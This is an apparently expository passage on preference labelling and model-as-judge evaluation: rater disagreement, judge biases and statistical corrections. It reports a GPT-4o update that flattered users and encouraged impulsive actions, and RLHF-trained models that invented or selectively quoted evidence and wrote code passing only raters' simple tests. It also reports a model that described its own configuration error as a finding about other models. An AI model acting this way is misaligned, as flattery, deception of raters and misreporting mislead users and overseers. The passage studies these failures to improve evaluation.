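Two things favor the yes-or-no judge in the first row, where it gets 76% on contested items against 47% for people. The judge has fewer options to choose from, which makes matching easier. Items also enter the contested group because these particular raters disagreed on them, which guarantees a low figure for the raters but not for an outside judge. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examined this selection effect in software tasks. When He and colleagues took one human out of the panel and treated that person as the judge, the person also appeared to outperform the remaining raters on contested code summaries.

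UPHELD asked raters a yes-or-no question instead of having them choose the better of two answers, so its figures don't translate directly into preference labels. In a pilot study, raters were asked which reply was more reasonable, but they struggled to rank one reasonable reply above another consistently, and the researchers switched to the yes-or-no question. Ziegler and colleagues had made the opposite change, from scores to comparisons. Comparing answers may be easier than judging each one separately when one is clearly better, but harder when both are good enough.

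### Why raters disagree

Raters can disagree because they are careless, the facts are hard to check, the instructions are unclear or their tastes differ. Using more careful raters would fix the carelessness but would not remove disagreements about taste.

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, tried to separate the causes of unreliable labels in Anthropic-HH, a widely used public set of human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. As their gold standard, they used eight reward models that scored well on a public benchmark. On 7% of response pairs, none of the eight models agreed with the human label, and on another 19%, only one to three did. At most three models agreed with the human label on 39% of harmlessness pairs and 21% of helpfulness pairs.

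The models could be wrong about some of these labels, so three annotators relabelled 160 of the pairs, with the extra options "both are good" and "both are bad". The new annotators agreed with an original label more often when more reward models had agreed with it. Some of the original labels were plainly wrong. For example, when a user asked what to buy their dog for Christmas, the rater preferred an answer that suggested talking to the dog over one that suggested a bed and toys.

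Such mistakes explained 64% of the cases in which all eight models and most of the new annotators rejected the original label, but only 2% of the cases in which the new annotators disagreed among themselves. Those disagreements mostly came from different views of how serious a fault was (37%), different views of which qualities mattered (29%), or questions that depended on personal taste (28%). The samples were small, with at most 40 pairs behind the 64%, but the difference between 64% and 2% is large.

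Wang and colleagues found a similar split in the same dataset with a different method. They trained ten reward models on it and averaged the margin by which each preferred the labelled winner. The average was negative for about a quarter of pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels. The original labels matched those from GPT-4, used as the gold standard, on 16% of the pairs with the lowest margins, 54% of those with margins near zero and 96% of those with the highest. Either answer could reasonably be labelled the winner in one pair near zero, where the user wanted help planning a running routine. One answer asked what kind of running they were interested in, and the other asked what kind of program they were looking for.

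Yeh and colleagues built a corrected dataset, HH-Clean, from their findings. They reversed the labels that all eight reward models disagreed with, removed the harmlessness pairs whose labels only one to three models agreed with, and kept the genuine differences of opinion. A Llama-3-8B model trained on HH-Clean with DPO won or tied against one trained on the original data on 77% of 100 prompts. Because GPT-4o judged the comparisons and the figure includes ties, the result doesn't establish that people would prefer the new model. The corrections also bring the labels closer to the reward models' preferences by design, but may not bring them closer to people's.

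#### Carelessness and test questions

Companies can look for careless raters by mixing test questions with known answers into the ordinary ones. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that a good test question must have a clear correct answer and look like the ordinary questions. A careful rater may fail a question on which opinion is evenly divided, and a careless rater who can spot the test questions can concentrate on them and rush through the rest.

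In one experiment, 90 raters recruited on Prolific, a website for paid research participants, picked the safer answer in each of nine pairs. Two pairs were test questions, and raters who got both right received a bonus worth half their base pay. For 45 raters, the test questions were ordinary pairs on which a reward model was almost certain. These raters averaged 92.2% on the other seven pairs if they passed the test and 81.1% if they failed. For the other 45, the same two pairs included an instruction to select a particular answer, as many surveys do. The gap between those who passed and those who failed was smaller in this group, 90.3% against 83.3%, but 90 raters are too few to establish a difference this small between the two methods.

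In one model of carelessness, a rater pays attention on a share $\theta$ of questions and picks one of the two answers at random on the others. If the raters who passed were always attentive, then those who failed were attentive on (0.811 − 0.5)/(0.922 − 0.5), or about 74%, of questions and guessed on the rest.

Adding test questions helps less than ordinary statistics would suggest, because raters who expect to pass comfortably can cut their effort to just enough to pass. Liu and colleagues prove that, with $n$ test questions, the variance in who earns the bonus then shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$. It would shrink exponentially if raters' effort were fixed at a level comfortably above the pass mark. Test questions also can't detect an error that careful raters share, since a rater who makes it will still pass on the easy pairs.

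#### Facts that are hard to check

Careful raters can still mislabel an answer if they lack the time or knowledge to verify it. Even experts with plenty of time make mistakes in hard subjects. An audit in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found errors in 30 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, a condensed matter physics test written by specialists. The audit also covered the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-written test of graduate-level knowledge. Of the 98 questions with rejected answers, it traced 86 to errors in the benchmark, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model. After the corrections, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on these physics questions rose from 47% to 79%.

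Errors in physics answer keys show what can happen when a gold label is wrong, although these keys are not preference labels. A model's correct answers are counted as errors, so its measured accuracy understates its real accuracy. Physicists can settle a disputed answer by redoing the calculation, but raters comparing two long medical or legal answers often have no equivalent check. Search tools and detailed guidelines can help them.

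#### Instructions and taste

When instructions are unclear, raters who would otherwise agree disagree because they are applying different criteria. One rater may reward a direct answer while another rewards a follow-up question that would make the answer more useful. Requiring raters to pick the better answer adds more noise. Many of the harmlessness pairs in Anthropic-HH contain two bad answers, and the original raters had no way to record that. Yeh and colleagues recommend a "both are bad" option so that developers can leave such pairs out of training.

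Clearer rules can raise agreement without making the labels more useful. If a company tells raters always to prefer the shorter answer, they will agree almost perfectly, but users who want detail will get worse answers. Some disagreement should remain because the better answer can depend on who is asking, as when one answer suggests a shopping trip and another suggests the zoo. OpenAI made the same point about personality in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, after withdrawing a model in 2025. It wrote that one default could not suit all of its 500 million weekly users.

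An evaluator can partly separate carelessness from differences in taste by showing the same pair to the same rater twice. Careless raters will often contradict themselves, while raters with different tastes will disagree with one another but stay consistent.

### When raters share the same error

People tend to approve of answers that sound confident, flatter them or look thorough, even when the answers are flawed. These errors are systematic, so adding raters does not remove them.

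The best-documented case of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in a product is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI traced its model's sycophancy partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. A thumbs-down often identifies a real failure, but users can also favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not report the effect of the votes alone.

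Before release, OpenAI gave the update to a small group of users, who seemed to like it, and the update also did well on the company's standard evaluations. None of these tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. The company later called this the wrong decision and said it would let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user tests look favourable. User approval had influenced both the training and the decision to release, so the release decision was not an independent check on the training.

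In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues had already tried to measure this kind of error experimentally. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In a programming task, it wrote code. Gold labels came from readers with no time limit for the first task and from a full set of software tests for the second. Paid raters had three minutes to judge an argument or ten minutes to judge a program, and earned more for correct judgments. They assessed the model's answers from before and after reinforcement learning.

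| Task and source of reward in training | Change in raters' approval | Raters' error rate before | Raters' error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, the two easiest software tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

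Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct answers barely changed. In the first row, raters approved 41% of the model's wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards, which is worse than a coin toss. The trained models invented or selectively quoted evidence from the story, and wrote programs that passed the simple tests raters tended to try.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, cast doubt on the cause. It reported major bugs in the training set-up that made it unrealistic and easy to exploit. In the reading task, the reward model never saw the story, so it could reward a plausible argument but could not check it. The model in training saw only the beginning of the story, which in nearly nine out of ten cases was not enough to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the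 Arena-vote version with the full story, a newer model and revised prompts, accuracy rose to about 70%, and they found no sign that the model was learning to mislead.

They did not repeat the tests with human raters or rerun the other two versions. Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately withheld the story to imitate people who have no time to read a long source. The original measurements still show that a persuasive wrong answer can badly mislead people under time pressure. But they are weak evidence that ordinary training on human preferences produces such answers, because this model had little chance to learn to answer correctly.

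## How closely do model judges agree with people, and where do they err?

People often disagree about which answer is better, so even a good model judge will often differ from any one person. A fairer standard is how often two people agree with each other. Recent judges meet that standard on some tasks and fall short on others. Many of their errors are related to features such as the order of the answers, their length or who wrote them.

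### Four kinds of judge

The simplest judge is a general-purpose chat model prompted with a user's request, two answers and instructions for comparing them. It writes a verdict, often after some reasoning. The evaluator can change the criteria by changing the prompt, and small changes in wording can affect the verdict. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) found in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* that the models they could run on their own machines often graded too leniently. Telling the grader to list an answer's weaknesses before scoring it made the grader stricter and brought its grades closer to those of a larger model.

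A fine-tuned judge is a language model trained further on examples of grading. Prometheus 2, for instance, scores single answers or compares two, using criteria the user supplies. An evaluator can keep a fixed copy of such a judge, whereas a company may change or withdraw a commercial model. But the training may not carry over to new tasks. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuned judges did well in particular settings but could not replace GPT-4 in general.

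A scalar reward model, the kind that Ouyang and colleagues used to train InstructGPT, scores each answer separately, and the evaluator picks the one with the higher score. The order of the answers therefore can't affect the result. The model outputs only a score, with no explanation, which makes its mistakes harder to spot.

A generative reward model writes an assessment before it gives a score or a verdict. Developers train it to reach verdicts that match preference labels, then use it to reward a policy. It differs from a fine-tuned judge mainly in how it is used, and it takes more compute per label than a scalar model because it has to generate text.

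### One judgment in both orders

Suppose a prompted judge compares the two answers about yellowing tomato leaves. Answer A, the short and useful one, comes first, and answer B, the long list, comes second. The judge gives a probability of 0.80 that the first answer is better, so its verdict is A. When the evaluator swaps the answers and asks again, the judge gives a probability of 0.60 that the first answer is better, so its verdict is now B.

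The evaluator can record a tie, discard the pair or combine the two probabilities. One way to combine them is to assume that the first position adds a fixed bonus $b$ to the log-odds of winning. If $p_1$ is the probability given to the first answer when A comes first, and $p_2$ the same when B comes first, then A's advantage $\delta$ and the bonus are

$$\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}\right], \qquad b = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} + \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}\right]$$

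Here the two log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41, so $\delta$ is 0.49 and $b$ is 0.90. Without the bonus, the judge would choose A with probability σ(0.49), or 62%. The judge slightly favours the better answer, but position influences its choice almost twice as much as content does. Evaluators can't easily run the same check on people, because people remember what they have just read.

### From MT-Bench to checklists

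Zheng, Chiang and colleagues popularized the use of models as judges in 2023 with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human votes on 85% of comparisons, and people agreed with one another on 81%. AlpacaEval, from the same year, used 805 single-turn prompts and reported how often a judge preferred a model's answer to a fixed reference model's answer.

As models improved, these tests no longer separated the best models well. Arena-Hard, which uses harder prompts from Arena's users, partly replaced them. Many newer evaluations give the judge a checklist for each task instead of asking which answer is better overall. Goel and colleagues, for example, had a model extract ten requirements for each research goal from a published paper. Other judges are agents that open files and run software before deciding. Researchers also test the judges on sets of difficult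 comparisons such as JudgeBench.

### How often judges and people agree

*Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique, 2026) compared model judges with individual people. In each dialogue, one language model played a customer with a given personality and another helped it book a hotel or restaurant. Two paid raters read each of 175 pairs of dialogues and chose the one the customer would have found more satisfying, or marked them about the same.

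The two judges, Gemma 4 and GPT-5-mini, matched an individual person's rating 59.0% of the time on average, while two people rating the same pair agreed 47.4% of the time. Excluding ties, the figures were 76.3% and 65.1%. The 47.4% figure has a standard error of nearly 4 points, so the size of the judges' lead is uncertain. The customer was also a model, so raters and judges were both guessing what an imaginary person would like.

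The two judges agreed with each other on 74% of pairs. On those pairs, excluding ties, they matched 83.2% of the raters' choices. An evaluator with two judges can therefore use their disagreements to find the pairs that most need a human label.

Goel and colleagues studied a task that demands more expertise. They trained a model to write research plans and asked machine learning experts to compare its plans with those of the original model. Three experts assessed each of 100 pairs of plans and were given 45 minutes per assessment. The table compares three model judges with the majority of the experts. The last column shows how often the experts and each judge preferred the trained model. The judges' figures in that column come from a larger sample than the experts'.

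| Labeller | Match with expert majority | Kappa | Win rate of trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 75.3% | 0.44 | 62.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 73.9% | 0.27 | 80.0% |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 50.0% | 0.08 | 51.8% |
| Experts | | | 70.0% |

GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini-2.5-Pro matched the experts almost equally often, but their kappas differ because Gemini chose the trained model more often. Since the experts usually preferred that model too, Gemini would have matched them often without reading the plans. The figures imply chance agreement of about 64% for Gemini and 56% for GPT-5-Thinking. The margins of error, about 9 points on the first two match rates and 0.2 on the kappas, are wide enough that the order of these two judges could change in a larger study.

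Raw agreement can be even more misleading on a single criterion. Asked which plan better met the stated requirements, Claude-4-Sonnet matched the experts on 78% of pairs, but its kappa was −0.09, slightly worse than chance. The experts favoured the trained model's plans so often that a judge could reach 78% without telling good plans from bad ones.

Agreement also depends on which quality is being judged. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden had five experts grade ChatInvent, an assistant used at the drug company AstraZeneca, on its answers to 30 questions. The experts agreed well on whether an answer was complete (Fleiss's kappa of 0.63), but much less on relevance, clarity of structure and staying within the assistant's intended scope (0.12 to 0.27). One expert marked a single answer as falling short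 of the intended scope, and another marked 13.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the four judges tested. Adding expert-graded examples to its prompt raised its agreement with the majority vote from 0.80 to 0.86. Thirty questions are too few to measure such a gain precisely, and averaging over all four qualities obscures how little the experts agreed on some of them. Another judge, Claude Opus 4.7, graded only 28 of the 30 answers because two questions, probably those about drug-like molecules, triggered its content filter.

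On GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, the company's automated grader agreed with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* cites this result.

### Comparing a judge with a majority vote

The dialogue study tested judges and people the same way, by how often they matched one person's choice. The research-plan study compared judges with the majority vote of three experts. A majority is easier for a good judge to match than a single person, because voting removes some individual mistakes. Comparing a judge's agreement with a majority to one person's agreement with another therefore overstates how well the judge does relative to people.

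Suppose every pair has one right answer and each rater finds it 77% of the time, independently of the others. An additional rater with the same accuracy would get these results:

| The additional rater's choice compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One other rater | 65% |
| The majority of three other raters | 70% |
| The majority of three raters, including the additional rater | 82% |

A judge exactly as accurate as one person would match the majority of three people on 70% of pairs. Two people agree with each other on 65%, so comparing the two figures would make the judge look 5 points better than a person. The third row shows the opposite mistake, where a rater is compared with a majority that includes their own vote and looks 12 points better than the equally accurate judge. A fair test leaves out one rater at a time and compares both that rater and the judge with the remaining raters.

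The three experts in the research-plan study were unanimous on 33 of the 100 pairs, preferring the trained model on 31 of them. When three people split two to one, one of the three possible pairings of people still agrees. If every expert chose a side on every pair, two experts therefore agreed 0.33 + 0.67/3 = 55% of the time, or a little more if tied pairs are left out. Under the simple model, a perfect judge would then match the majority on between 73% and 80% of pairs, so GPT-5-Thinking's 75.3% may be close to the best score any judge could get from these labels.

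### Consistent judges can be wrong

An evaluator with no human labels can detect a judge's random errors by asking it the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. This check misses systematic errors, because the judge repeats them.

Tiwari found that model judges can score consistently and still agree poorly with people. Nine people scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, and two small judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored each answer three times. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. Yet their scores had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average human score. Even the higher correlation means that the judge's scores account for only about 12% of the variation in the average human score.

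Both judges' scores were too high, LLaMA's by 23 points on average and Qwen's by 9.5. Subtracting a constant from each judge's scores would correct this average error but wouldn't improve the correlations. Disagreement among the human raters can't explain the low correlations, since the average correlation between two raters was 0.967.

These judges are old and small by the standards of 2026, and the answers came from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, so the correlations probably understate what current judges can do. The warning about consistency still applies to stronger models. When Granqvist and colleagues ran each judge three times, Claude Opus 4.7 had a kappa of 0.92 between its runs. The experts were less consistent, repeating their grades 82% of the time on questions they saw twice. Despite Claude's consistency, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed more closely with the experts.

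### Single verdicts and rankings

A judge can get many individual pairs wrong and still rank models correctly if its mistakes mostly cancel out, as they did in the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues. Rankings are especially stable when the models differ widely. In *EUDAIMONIA*, which measures how often models break rules about flattery and false intimacy, violation rates ranged from about 14% to 67%. Replacing the judge, Claude Opus 4.6, with GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro left the order of 26 models almost unchanged, with a Spearman correlation of at least 0.96, where 1 means identical rankings. The three judges may share errors, so their agreement with one another is weaker evidence than agreement with people.

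When two models are close, the choice of judge can decide which one wins. Goel and colleagues also trained a model on research goals from many scientific fields and compared its plans with those of the original model. Gemini-2.5-Pro preferred the trained model's plans 65% of the time, GPT-5-Thinking 56% and Claude-4-Sonnet 29%. The leading models on Arena are so close that a judge with a small bias towards one of them could reverse their order.

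A judge can also rank models correctly but score them wrongly. The Center for AI Safety tests whether AI agents can complete freelance projects well enough for a paying client to accept the work. It built a judge that opens the files and inspects the work, and set the judge's pass mark using four earlier models. People had accepted 3.3% of those models' work and the judge accepted about 3%, but the judge was far too lenient on two newer models.

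| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge's ranking of the models still had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking. In one project that shows how a judge can be fooled, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was malformed. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the geometry, and current agents often can't operate 3D software reliably.

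In other settings, judges are too strict. Goel and colleagues had experts and model judges check whether the trained model's plans met each item on a checklist. GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the experts 95% of the time when they said a plan failed an item, but only 29% of the time when they said it met the item. The experts accepted partial solutions that the judge rejected. Overall, GPT-5-Thinking matched the experts on 40% of items, although it had matched their majority on 75% of direct comparisons between plans.

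Scores from different judges can also have different baselines. Shoaeinaeini and colleagues asked their two judges to rate from 1 to 5 how well the assistant adapted to the customer's personality. When the assistant knew nothing about the customer, Gemma 4's ratings averaged 1.38 and GPT-5-mini's averaged 3.06. The judges' individual ratings correlated at only 0.15, but the two agreed closely on which personalities gained most when the assistant was told about them (a correlation of 0.92). Differences between conditions were therefore much more trustworthy than the scores.

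### Answer order

A language model reads the second answer with the first already in its context, which can change how it compares them. It may also be more likely to write one label, such as "A", whatever the answers contain. Swapping the answers reveals both effects.

Zheng and colleagues tested in 2023 whether the order of answers changes a model judge's verdict, using pairs of similar answers written by GPT-3.5. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, and in 30% of cases it chose whichever answer came first. Pairs with a clear winner should produce fewer reversals, and these figures are for a model now more than three years old. An evaluator can measure the effect in a current judge by having it compare a few hundred pairs in both orders.

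Shoaeinaeini and colleagues randomized the order of the answers, which keeps a judge's position bias from favoring either model in the win rate but doesn't correct individual labels. If a judge always chooses the first of two answers, random ordering makes its labels random, and a training set would include the wrong ones. Asking the judge in both orders takes twice as many queries but shows which labels depend on position.

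### Length and style

Judges can favour long answers for two reasons. Some prefer length itself, perhaps because they learned from human labels in which longer answers often won. A long answer is also likely to cover more of the points on a judge's checklist, so the judge may reward length even if it has no preference for it.

When human labels are the gold standard, a model judge's preference for longer answers is an error only to the extent that it exceeds people's own. Arena's voters also favoured longer answers, but in the summary comparisons by Rafailov and colleagues, GPT-4 favoured longer summaries more strongly than people did.

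AlpacaEval gave the clearest measure of how much length could matter. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked the same GPT-4 model for concise or for detailed answers. Its win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, depending only on the request. They corrected for this with a regression that predicts the judge's choice on prompt $x$ between model $m$ and the reference model $b$:

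$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The first two terms compare the models' general quality. In the third, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the length difference, and $\phi_m$ measures how much length affects the choice. The tanh function flattens out, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from further padding. The last term allows for one model being better suited to some prompts, and $\gamma_x$ describes the prompt's difficulty.

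After fitting the regression, the evaluator sets the length term to zero and averages the predictions over all prompts. The result estimates how often the model would have won if both answers had been equally long. Suppose a model wins 60% of comparisons, its answers are always one standard deviation longer than the reference, and $\phi_m$ is 0.6. Its log-odds of winning are 0.41, and the length term contributes 0.6 × tanh(1) = 0.46. Without that term, the log-odds are −0.05 and the win rate is 49%.

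The correction narrowed the range of win rates for concise and detailed answers to 41.9%–51.6% and raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98. Like Arena's style adjustment, the regression can control for headings, lists and bold text, but it may count part of the benefit of a useful explanation as bias.

A length limit avoids the need for a regression. After their model's plans grew much longer during training in early experiments, Goel and colleagues limited each final plan to 750 words but let the model reason for as long as it needed. A plan over the limit lost a full point on a 0-to-1 scale. The limit prevents padding but can't be used for tasks that need long answers.

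The preferred length also depends on the task, so a warning against long answers can be the wrong instruction. Shoaeinaeini and colleagues instead told their judges not to favour shorter dialogues, because a short booking conversation can look efficient even when the customer wanted more help.

### Reluctance to call ties

In the dialogue study, people marked 22% of their ratings as ties. GPT-5-mini called a tie on 7.4% of pairs and Gemma 4 on 0.6%. A judge can nearly always find some difference between two answers. Unless the prompt defines how large a difference must be to count, the judge may pick a winner even when the difference would not matter to a person.

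More than half of Gemma 4's disagreements with people were ties that it missed. It failed to match about 141 of the 350 ratings. In about 77 of those, the person had called a tie, and in about 63 the person had chosen the other dialogue. GPT-5-mini rarely called a tie, but when it did, people were more likely to call one too. They did so in about 10 of the 26 ratings of those pairs (38%), compared with 22% of ratings overall.

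When a judge has to pick a winner in comparisons that people call ties, the win rate changes little if the judge splits them evenly, but it changes more if another bias decides them. Suppose people call 22% of comparisons ties and split the rest equally between two models. If each tie counts as half a win, both models have a win rate of 50%. If a judge instead gives three quarters of the ties to the model with longer answers, that model's win rate rises to 55.5% (39% + 16.5%). In training, each of these tied pairs would teach the policy a preference that people don't have.

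An evaluator can treat a pair as a tie when the judge's verdict changes with the order of the responses, or when its average probability is close to 50%. The evaluator can choose the cut-off so that the judge calls about as many ties as people do on a sample that both have labelled. The judge and people may still call ties on different pairs, so the evaluator should also compare their labels pair by pair.

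### Preference for the judge's own answers

A judge may favour its own answers because their wording and structure resemble what it would write. It may also miss mistakes that it tends to make. In an experiment described by Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) in *We tried to automate Epoch*, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of runs returned no answer, and then reported these failures as a finding about the models. If the same model graded that report, it might easily accept the mistake again.

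This bias is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may really be better. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10 points higher than people did, and Claude-v1 about 25 points higher. But both also favoured some other models, GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the researchers considered the data too limited to show whether the judges were biased towards their own answers.

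Evidence from current models is stronger because it includes a comparison in which the model's answer was worse than the human's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, yet the models preferred their own output to better human work. Higher quality can't explain that preference, but a general preference for machine-written text could. Comparing the models' output with that of other models would help to separate this from self-preference.

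Greater capability doesn't seem to reduce model judges' bias towards their own answers. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less biased than weaker ones and were sometimes more biased.

Self-preference is stronger in some settings than in others. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, had models with different trained characters score the same stories. The judge's character changed the scores, but judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly. In *EUDAIMONIA*, the judge, Claude Opus 4.6, found a violation rate of 13.8% for Grok 4.7 and 28.6% for the newer Claude Opus 5.5. Self-preference may be weaker when a judge checks for specific faults than when it chooses the better answer overall, though these studies didn't test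 that directly.

The usual remedy for judges favoring their own answers is to choose a judge from another developer or to average several judges. Goel and colleagues used three judges, including GPT-5-Thinking, which was also one of the models being ranked. GPT-5-Thinking came first, and the same pattern held when they removed its grades. The Center for AI Safety found a separate critic useful for agents that check work before delivering it, because the agents doing the work tended to be too optimistic about it.

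### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model trained on data that the judge, or a related model, wrote or labelled. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) called this preference leakage. Two models are related if one was trained from the other or if they belong to the same family. The trained model picks up some traits of the model that wrote or labelled its data, and the judge then rewards those traits as quality.

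To measure how much a judge favors models trained on its own data, an evaluator can train two copies of a model, one on data from model X and the other on data from model Y, and have both X and Y judge the two students' answers. Suppose X's student wins 60% of comparisons when X judges but only 45% when Y does. Both judges read the same answers, so differences in the students' quality can't explain the 15-point gap. The gap might still reflect the judges' different preferences, but each student has also learned to satisfy the preferences of the judge that supplied its training data.

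In experiments of this kind, Li and colleagues found almost no leakage for some pairs of judges, but a relative gain of more than 20% for the judge's own student in others. The effect was much larger when students copied the labeller's answers than when they learned from preference pairs through DPO. This is somewhat reassuring for preference training, where the labeller may only choose between answers the policy wrote.

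An unrelated judge is safer but can be hard to identify, because developers don't always publish where their training data came from and text written by popular models is now common on the web. A judge can also influence a model without labelling any preference pairs. In the research-plan study, Claude-4-Sonnet helped choose the training examples, its grades decided when training stopped, and it was one of the three final judges. This doesn't seem to have helped the trained model, since Claude preferred the trained model's plans less often than either of the other judges did. The experts' 70% win rate is better evidence of the improvement, because their verdicts didn't depend on any model's preferences.

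## How can a small set of human labels correct a model judge?

A judge that agrees with people on most pairs can still get a win rate badly wrong. An evaluator can measure and remove the judge's bias by having people label a calibration set, a small random sample of the comparisons that the judge labels. The number of human labels still limits how precise the corrected win rate can be.

### How a judge's errors change the win rate

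Take two models, A and B, and leave out ties. People prefer A in a share $w$ of comparisons, which is the human win rate. The judge's sensitivity, $q_1$, is the probability that it picks A when people prefer A. Its specificity, $q_0$, is the probability that it picks B when people prefer B. The judge picks A correctly in a share $wq_1$ of all comparisons and wrongly in a share $(1-w)(1-q_0)$, so it reports a win rate of

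$$p = w q_1 + (1-w)(1-q_0)$$

If people prefer A 60% of the time and the judge agrees with them 75% of the time whichever answer they prefer, the judge picks A in 55% of comparisons. That total includes 45% where people also prefer A and 10% where they prefer B. Like the random errors described earlier, equal error rates shrink the winner's lead but can't reverse it if the judge is better than chance.

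Unequal error rates can make a judge pick the wrong winner. Suppose the judge favours long answers and model A writes longer ones, so that $q_1$ is 0.85 and $q_0$ is 0.65. If people prefer A 48% of the time, the judge picks A correctly in 40.8% of comparisons and wrongly in 18.2%, which gives A a 59% win rate. This judge agrees with people on 74.6% of pairs, almost exactly as often as the other judge, but it picks the wrong winner overall. It would give A a majority whenever people prefer A more than 30% of the time.

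A judge's agreement rate with human labels doesn't show whether its errors make a model's score too high or too low. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge with an agreement rate of $r$ can misstate a score by as much as $1-r$ in either direction, which is 25 points at 75% agreement. If two models' true scores are 2 points apart, the judge would need an agreement rate above 99% on each model to guarantee that it ranks them correctly.

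They also used Llama 3 70B's answers in place of the answer key for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama answers 79% of the questions correctly, but the resulting ranking of the top ten models was badly scrambled. A model loses a mark when it correctly answers a question that Llama gets wrong, which hurts the best models most.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

An evaluator who knows $q_1$ and $q_0$ can solve the equation for $w$:

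$$w = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

For the judge that reported 59%, this gives (0.59 + 0.65 − 1)/(0.85 + 0.65 − 1) = 0.24/0.50, or 48%, which is the true human win rate. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied it to model judges.

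The denominator is known as Youden's $J$. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate $q_1$ and $q_0$ from the calibration set, and dividing by $J$ magnifies any error in those estimates. With $n$ pairs that only the judge has labelled, and a calibration set in which people preferred A on $m_1$ pairs and B on $m_0$, the variance of the corrected win rate is approximately

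$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-w)^2\,q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \frac{w^2\,q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

With 10,000 judge labels and 200 human labels, the corrected 48% has a standard error of 6.1 points. The correction has removed the bias, but the estimate is less precise than one from the 200 human labels alone, which would have a standard error of 3.5 points.

In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 calibration labels are enough for a 95% interval less than 10 points wide. The corrected estimate in that example is 0%, and the interval is narrow partly because they cut it off at zero. A close contest scored by the judge above would need about 1,100 human labels.

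### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) measures the judge's average error directly, without estimating its sensitivity and specificity. Write each label as 1 for A and 0 for B. On the $m$ calibration pairs, $Y_j$ is the human label and $\hat Y_j$ the judge's. On the $n$ other pairs, the judge gives A a win rate of $\hat p$. The PPI estimate is

$$\hat w_{\text{PPI}} = \hat p + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(Y_j - \hat Y_j\right)$$

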